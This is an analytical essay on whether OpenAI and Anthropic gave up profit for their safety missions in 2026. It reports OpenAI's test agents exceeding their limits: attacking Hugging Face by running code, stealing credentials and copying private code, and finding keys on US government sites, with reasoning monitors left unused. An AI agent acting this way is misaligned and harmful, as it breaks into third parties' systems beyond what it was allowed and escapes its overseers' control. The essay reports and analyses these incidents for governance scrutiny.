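| June 27 | OpenAI's responders trace suspicious activity to the test but advise that stopping it "was not required". |
| July 4 | The agents crash an internal server. |
| July 7 | OpenAI, having patched the server, resumes the tests. |
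| Mid-July | About 700 agents take part in a weekend attack on Hugging Face. They run code on its servers, steal credentials and copy private code. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose models were responsible. |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that they were its own. |

OpenAI took about a week to realise that its models were behind the attack. It had software to monitor models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not run it on these tests.

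The decision on June 27 is the most revealing. The mission-only rule had been in force for eight months, and stopping the test would have delayed OpenAI but done it little other harm. A company that gave great weight to strangers' safety would probably have stopped. But the responders may simply have misjudged the danger, as people with any motive can. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the responders told Kolter's committee. Models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems during tests, so the failure wasn't unique to OpenAI or to companies with a mission.

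OpenAI's published rules gave the public little legal protection in the Hugging Face case. In May, OpenAI (2026) had issued a second, narrower document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with new laws in California and Europe. OpenAI called the older Preparedness Framework the foundation of its safety practices, but Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI risks penalties under California's AI safety law only for violating the newer document. That document mostly covers models that people outside the company can use, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test.

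### Two pauses and a shelved model

Fifteen states demanded an explanation from OpenAI on August 3. *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026) accused the company of a "complete lack of oversight and transparency". The states' letter warned that OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws.

Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it was pausing some of its training and testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI was supposed to stop further development at that level. The pause was therefore, at least in part, a rare case of a company honouring a commitment to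 pause when it became burdensome.

It was only a partial success. OpenAI had also said it would work out safeguards for a critical model before building one, but had not done so. It restarted its largest training run on August 28 and had launched GPT-6 Astra by September 11.

The second pause followed more incidents, which OpenAI disclosed on September 25. It said its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal government websites over the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes agents that found developers' keys to a Department of Education system, and others that took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. The agents did not appear to have exposed anything secret, but the public again learned of the incidents weeks or months after they happened.

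Condon reports that OpenAI decided to pause within hours of this disclosure, which would suggest that bad publicity caused the pause. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, gives the dates of the pause as September 20 to October 1. If that is right, OpenAI stopped five days before the public heard about the government websites, and publicity is a weaker explanation. The earlier date comes from OpenAI, and no outsider has confirmed it.

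On September 28 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. The delay protected the public, but also customers, who don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so a profit-seeking company might well have held the model back too. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

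### The delayed share offering

Altman also gave safety as the reason for not taking OpenAI public in 2026. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, reports a September interview in which Altman said it was "an ill-advised moment to go public". He defended OpenAI's complicated structure by saying the company must be free to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders".

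OpenAI already had a financial reason to delay its listing before the Hugging Face attack. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, describes reports in June that Altman had turned down an earlier listing at a lower price. Shares in SpaceX had also fallen sharply after their first rise, which made it a poor time for another very large offering.

OpenAI also kept seeking investors' money while it waited to list. In the month of Altman's interview, it was trying to raise $30 billion privately at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By December it had cut its target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion because demand was weak, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). The listing should now take place in the first half of 2027. The delay may have been sensible for safety, since it spares OpenAI the quarterly pressure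 of the stock market for a little longer, but it is very weak evidence that OpenAI made a sacrifice.

### California's lawsuit

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who had negotiated the 2025 agreement, sued OpenAI. He alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). He also claims that the attack was "only one of 80 known incidents" and the predictable result of a culture that puts growth first (Wells, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had improved safety since the summer.

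No court has yet tested these allegations. If Bonta can prove that managers knew of the danger and carried on to save time, that would be strong evidence that OpenAI put commercial pressure ahead of its mission. Proof only that the safeguards were poor would be evidence about OpenAI's competence more than its motives.

The suit accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety claims and of creating a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with the public's rights (Associated Press' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026)). A state could bring the same claims against a company with no mission. They are much easier to argue than a claim that directors had privately considered shareholders' interests, so the special duty that the attorneys general negotiated may matter less than ordinary law.

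### Which acts cost money, and why OpenAI did them

| Act | Cost to OpenAI | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the nonprofit in control (2025) | Probably a lower price from investors | Law |
| The safety committee's two formal delays | Some lost sales, amount unknown | Mission |
| The two pauses (August and September 2026) | Lost research time | Fear of liability and damage to reputation, with some help from the mission |
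| More monitoring of models | About 20% more computing during development | The same |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | A few weeks' sales of a better model | Reputation with customers, and perhaps mission |
| Delaying the share offering | No clear cost | The share price and market conditions |

The figure for monitoring comes from eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI says it won't pass the cost of monitoring directly to customers, so the money should come out of profits.

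The pauses may have cost OpenAI less than they seem to have. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the company was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. Computers that aren't training a new model can serve paying customers. Even a company that cared nothing about safety could have profited from a pause. Suppose that an 11-day delay costs $300 million, and that another attack like the one on Hugging Face would cost $3 billion in damages and lost business. The pause then pays for itself if it makes another attack at least ten percentage points less likely.

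OpenAI had reason to fear liability by August. Besides the 15 states' letter, it already faced a suit from the Florida Attorney General's Office, which accused the company and Altman of putting speed and commercial gain ahead of users' safety. Fear of new federal rules is a less likely motive, since President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

OpenAI also had to consider its staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026) that the company was making a legitimate effort not to release misaligned models, meaning ones that act against their developers' intentions. He also thought its researchers' concerns had made a pause necessary. If so, the mission may have influenced the company through the people it had attracted.

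The strongest evidence against the mission as the main explanation is that OpenAI acted differently in June and August under the same mission, directors' duty and committee. In June, when no outsider knew about the agents, it let the test continue. In August, after Hugging Face, the press and 15 states had become involved, it paused. By then it had also learned how dangerous the agents were. A company that cared only about the public would have reacted to that too, so the comparison doesn't rule the mission out. But based on what outsiders know so far, exposure changed OpenAI's conduct more than its legal duty to the mission did.

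The committee's two earlier delays are evidence against this judgment, and details about them could change it. OpenAI's first annual report on its mission was due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to include when and why the committee delayed a model, and what the committee knew before the attack.

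## Anthropic: a listed company with a safety mission

OpenAI's founders set it up as a charity in 2015, and its leaders have been changing that structure ever since. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started their own company in 2021. "They could have chosen whatever structure they wanted," Jesse Fried told Gioino. Anthropic's structure is therefore better evidence of its founders' aims than OpenAI's is. But that choice doesn't show whether the structure still restrains them, now that the company has public shareholders and has promised its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars.

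### Who controls the company

*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains the five classes of shares that came with the November 2026 offering.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote between them | Yes |
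| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to shareholders. The founders' votes come from the single Class F share, so they would keep control even if they gave away 98% of their other shares. If most of them can't agree how to vote it, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of Class A holders. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board will then divide into three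 groups serving staggered three-year terms, which slows a hostile takeover.

The trust has five seats, four of which were filled at the time of the filing. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. The four were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

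Accounts of the trust's powers differ. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, describes a trust that can block important decisions under rules Anthropic had not disclosed. But Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) notes that the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over strategy or daily management. Both accounts can be right if the trust blocks decisions through the directors it elects. Anthropic must warn the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which would give those directors time to object.

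The trust has hardly ever had the board majority it is entitled to. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of the trust's four directors resigned in May 2026 and that the seat was still empty on October 7. The trust had appointed another of the four, Vas Narasimhan, only in mid-April, so it had held all four seats for less than seven weeks. After the resignation, it had elected three of the remaining six directors. The others were Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. If a vote split three to three, Dario Amodei could usually break the tie as chief executive. Finding a good director takes time, but trustees worried about losing a vote would probably have filled the seat sooner.

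### How the trust can end

The rule for overriding the trust has changed at least once.

| Date of the account | Who could override the trust without the trustees' consent | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | A supermajority of stockholders, with the required share rising over time | Morley and colleagues |
| June 1, 2026 | A supermajority of investors, who could end the trust and remove its directors | Gioino |
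| November 21, 2026 | All seven co-founders, together with a majority of shareholders who have votes | NPR |

The first version comes from Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), the outside lawyers who helped Anthropic design the trust. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, they called the supermajority provision "a kind of failsafe" that protected stockholders from the trustees, but did not say how large the supermajority had to be. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, objected that outsiders had no evidence the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

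The latest account of how the trust can be overruled comes from NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). On the cover of the October prospectus, Anthropic describes the trust's power to elect and remove directors but gives no rule for ending the trust. The company's charter had no such rule earlier that month either. According to loops, the charter let shareholders convert the trust's special share into an ordinary one only if the trust agreed, so any way of ending the trust without its consent had to be in the unpublished trust agreement. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees overrule the trust together, which fits NPR's account.

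NPR's wording leaves unclear whether the founders' 50.1% counts towards the majority of shareholders. If it does, the seven founders could end the trust without anyone else's support. Mowshowitz and the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita describe the founders as needing the employees, which suggests that the 50.1% doesn't count, or that employees have a separate vote. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the trust agreement.

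In either case the change moves power from investors to founders. Fried had praised the old rule because guardians who feared removal would not go too far. Outside investors can now remove them only if every founder agrees, so the trust is safer from those investors than it was in June. The founders also cannot end the trust if any one of the seven objects. If each founder had an independent 80% chance of wanting to end it, all seven would agree only 21% of the time. But they have worked together for years and two are siblings, so they are likely to agree much more often.

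### What the prospectus promises

Anthropic tells investors that it has the ordinary balancing duty of a public benefit corporation (PBC), which doesn't put the mission first. On paper, OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty, because they must consider only the mission in decisions about safety. But Anthropic has warned investors that its directors might put safety ahead of profit in a particular decision.

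Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). They include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). Anthropic also admits that its models might develop too fast for it to put adequate safety measures in place. It says this could lead to more safety incidents, action by regulators and damage to its reputation, all of which could hurt the business.

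Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, criticises the filing for including little about risks to the public, and wants AI companies to write a second prospectus for the public. This reveals little about Anthropic's motives, because securities law requires a company to describe risks to investors. But a second prospectus would be useful, because in the Panalba experiment a duty to stakeholders changed boards' decisions only when the boards also saw figures for the harm.

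Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down what it would give up for safety. If it did, it had a commercial reason, because investors might otherwise have paid less for its shares. The prospectus is therefore weak evidence of how the company would behave in a crisis.

### What a delay would now cost

NPR reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from the public offering and $26 billion from a private placement. Anthropic later gave a figure of about $93.5 billion for the offering, which is 15% higher. Underwriters commonly have an option to buy 15% more shares, which could explain the difference.

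The offering also gave the staff's holdings a daily market price. NPR puts the combined holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at an estimated $232 billion, and each co-founder's stake at more than $20 billion. That is an average of about $44 million per employee, or at most about $17 million for the others if the total includes the founders. If a postponed model caused the share price to fall by 5%, the employees, who would have to recommend the postponement, would together lose $11.6 billion on paper.

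Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, according to a November 2026 report in Fortune on an updated filing. The company would need about 13 years to earn that much revenue at its third-quarter rate. Other figures cover fewer of the commitments. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) gives $417 billion for computing and infrastructure leases alone, and Mowshowitz estimated about $800 billion for computing from the October filing.

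Some of the financing adds pressure to release products. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. If Anthropic held back a product and missed a target, Google, a competitor, could decide to withhold money Anthropic was counting on. The Broadcom notes, which pay for chips, carry 9% interest that is added to the debt. On the full $42 billion, that would be about $3.8 billion in the first year, whether or not Anthropic had a new model to sell.

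Tallarita told NPR that if directors put safety first and hurt profits, the share price would react and investors would have reason to press the company. He also thought founders and employees might "ally against the trustee" in a dispute over whether to delay a model for more tests. Since outside shareholders can't win a vote, the pressure he describes would have to come mainly through staff pay and the terms of future financing. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the new wealth to "raise the temperature and egos and sense of stakes". She told the Associated Press that the real test would come when serving the public became costly.

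Amodei answered these doubts at the Nasdaq stock exchange on November 19. He promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and that people could still control them. He said that the company would "not bend to either business nor political pressure" and that the offering had put it in a stronger financial position to do the right thing.

He has a point about the money. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand before the offering, so Anthropic could survive a delay of several months that would have ruined it in 2022. The founders have also promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which would leave each with about $4 billion at the offering price and would not reduce their votes. But in the prospectus, Mowshowitz found, Anthropic says it will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort, while Amodei's promise in his speech had no such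 condition. Perhaps Amodei meant that Anthropic would delay an individual model it thought unsafe, and the filing is about the general pace of progress. But if a model were too dangerous to train and a rival were about to train one like it, Anthropic could not follow both the speech and the prospectus.

The company has also put shares equal to about 5% of its stock, worth about $70 billion at the offering price, into a Public Benefit Fund. A large sum for the mission therefore depends on the share price, as with the OpenAI Foundation's holding, and this creates the same reason to avoid a costly delay.

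### Version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy

Nine months before the offering, Anthropic changed the promise that could have cost it the most money. In the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised not to train a more dangerous model until it had adequate safeguards. Version 3, dated February 24, 2026, dropped that promise. TIME reported that month that Anthropic would now delay development only if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

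Anthropic gave several reasons. If one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace of development, and the world might be less safe. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone when competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic also said that tests had turned out to be too crude to show whether a model had crossed a danger limit, that some of the strongest security measures were beyond any single company, and that governments had been slow to act. In return, it promised regular public reports on the risks of its models, with outside review of some of them, and a published plan for improving its safeguards.

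The first reason is the race argument. A company devoted to safety could sincerely accept it, but it leads to the same choice a company devoted to profit would make anyway. Anthropic had just raised $30 billion when it changed the policy, so it was not short of money. But customers can switch to another model within days, and Anthropic might have lost its place among the leading developers if it had paused for even a few months.

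The timing of the new policy deserves more attention than the reasons for it. Six weeks later Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to sell to the public. Mythos must have been well advanced when the policy took effect. If internal records showed that it would have forced a pause under the old rules, that would strongly suggest Anthropic changed the rules to avoid one. If Mythos would have passed under the old rules too, the official explanation would be more believable. The outcome is weak evidence about the trust, because its appointees did not yet have a majority on the board in February.

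Under Version 3, Anthropic itself judges whether it is ahead of its rivals, and a company that wanted to avoid pausing could always find a rival that was ahead on something. Anthropic could make its promise more credible by choosing a measure of the lead in advance and letting an outside reviewer apply it.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

In the same week, Anthropic kept a different promise at considerable cost. It had a contract worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon, which wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until February 27, 2026, to agree and threatened to declare it a "supply chain risk", a label normally meant for firms linked to foreign adversaries. Amodei refused. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's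 products, and Hegseth carried out his threat.

These two limits mostly protect people with no connection to Anthropic, such as citizens whose movements a government might track or bystanders whom a weapon might mistake for soldiers. The refusal is therefore a better test of concern for diffuse risk than most safety measures, which also protect customers. Anthropic knew about the threat before it refused. The contract was worth only about 1% of the revenue Anthropic would earn in the third quarter, but the label could drive away any customer that sold to the Pentagon. Anthropic later told a court that the government's actions could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

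The refusal can also be explained commercially. Within days, Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. The refusal probably also pleased employees, many of whom could have found another job within a week. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons partly on the grounds that today's models are too unreliable for them, and a weapon that ran on Claude and killed the wrong people would have been disastrous for the brand.

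These benefits were much less certain than the losses when Amodei made the decision, so the company's mission is the better explanation for it. That explanation would be weaker if emails showed that managers had expected a surge of customers, and stronger if Anthropic had turned down similar work without publicity. The refusal doesn't show that a mission reliably leads to such conduct. Within hours of the deadline, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Altman said the agreement contained protections against the same two uses, but OpenAI had accepted the wording on lawful purposes that Anthropic had rejected.

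The eventual cost may be lower than Anthropic feared. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), a federal court in California ruled on August 27 that the designation was unlawful retaliation. The prospectus still listed the Pentagon among its risk factors two months later.

Version 3 and the Pentagon dispute together give some indication of how much Anthropic will sacrifice. It gave up a contract, and risked much more, to keep limits on how one customer used its models, but it would not keep a promise that might have made it fall behind its competitors. A company that wanted only profit would probably have yielded on both, while a company that put safety above everything else would have found it much harder to give up the promise. Anthropic would explain the difference by saying that its influence on safety depends on staying at the frontier, and these two decisions alone are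 not enough to refute that.

### The restricted release of Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including all the major operating systems and web browsers. An attacker could have used the same ability to break in. Anthropic withheld the model from general sale and gave access to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair their software first. It also offered up to $100 million worth of free use.

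The danger was real. According to the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview was the first model to defeat its small simulated company network, although that network had weak defences. Holding back such a model fits the mission reading well, because hacking is mostly a diffuse risk. The restriction also cost Anthropic money. Its revenue was running at about $30 billion a year at the time. If a general release would have raised that by 10%, each month of restriction cost about $250 million in lost revenue, on top of the free use.

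Critics suggested that Anthropic had commercial reasons to restrict the release. Mythos was expensive to run and Anthropic was short of computing power, so it might not have been able to serve the public anyway. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell is good advertising, and the 50 organisations included some of the largest potential customers in the world. A company that sold an easy-to-use hacking tool would also face lawsuits and new regulation. The release is therefore weaker evidence than the Pentagon dispute, since a restricted launch could have been the most profitable option.

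Two facts would help to separate the explanations. One is how much spare computing power Anthropic had in April, because a company with plenty would have been giving up sales it could have made. The other is what decided when it widened access to such models. A company worried about harm would wait for the software repairs and for safeguards that outsiders had tested, while one worried about sales would wait only until it had enough chips or a rival released something similar. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus, quoted by NPR, that there is no assurance "that we will correctly identify which capabilities require restriction".

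### Amodei's proposals on pacing

Version 3 shifted much of the burden from Anthropic's own promises to rules for everybody, and in September Amodei began to ask for those rules. In an essay that NPR quotes, he wrote that building AI too fast is reckless but that not building it would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he set out what a law for the leading developers should contain:

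- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit them to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company.
- The government could block training runs that it considered too risky.
- A developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

He does not support a general pause. Altman, Hassabis and Musk had backed his call in September, but David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term means that companies get rules that serve their own interests instead of the public's.

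The simplest version of this charge is that rules burden small companies more than large ones. If complying cost $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue on it, while a rival with $1 billion in revenue would spend 5%. Amodei's plan covers only the leading developers, so it would spare most startups, but it could still slow the companies most likely to catch up.

The waiting period shows why Anthropic's motive is hard to infer. Suppose Anthropic finishes a much stronger model 60 days before its nearest rival, and each wants to use its model to build the next. If a law makes both wait 75 days, Anthropic starts its next model on day 75 and the rival on day 135, so Anthropic keeps its lead. If Anthropic waits alone, the rival starts on day 60, 15 days ahead of Anthropic. A company would prefer the law to waiting alone whether it wanted safety, because the law slows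 everyone, or profit, because the law preserves its lead.

The timing gives the sceptics some support. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's models fared poorly against OpenAI's in the third quarter, and the company's growth slowed sharply. A company losing ground has more reason than usual to want everyone to slow down. But Altman, whose company was gaining, also supported the call. Anthropic's founders had warned about these dangers long before the company had revenue to protect. The plan would also slow Anthropic's core strategy, which Mowshowitz says is to use AI to improve AI.

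Amodei's reasons for wanting the rules don't affect whether the rules are good. The useful evidence for predicting Anthropic's conduct is what it does before any law passes. Mowshowitz reports that it is willing to accept embedded evaluators on its own, which means it gives up some secrecy and lets outsiders see bad news early. Waiting to start its next model would be a much larger sacrifice. With a lead of 100 days, Anthropic could wait 75 days alone and still start 25 days before its rival. A company interested only in profit would not give up those 75 days. Version 3 would require Anthropic to consider waiting if its leaders also thought the risk of catastrophe significant, and its decision would be the first clear test of whether Amodei meant what he said at the Nasdaq.
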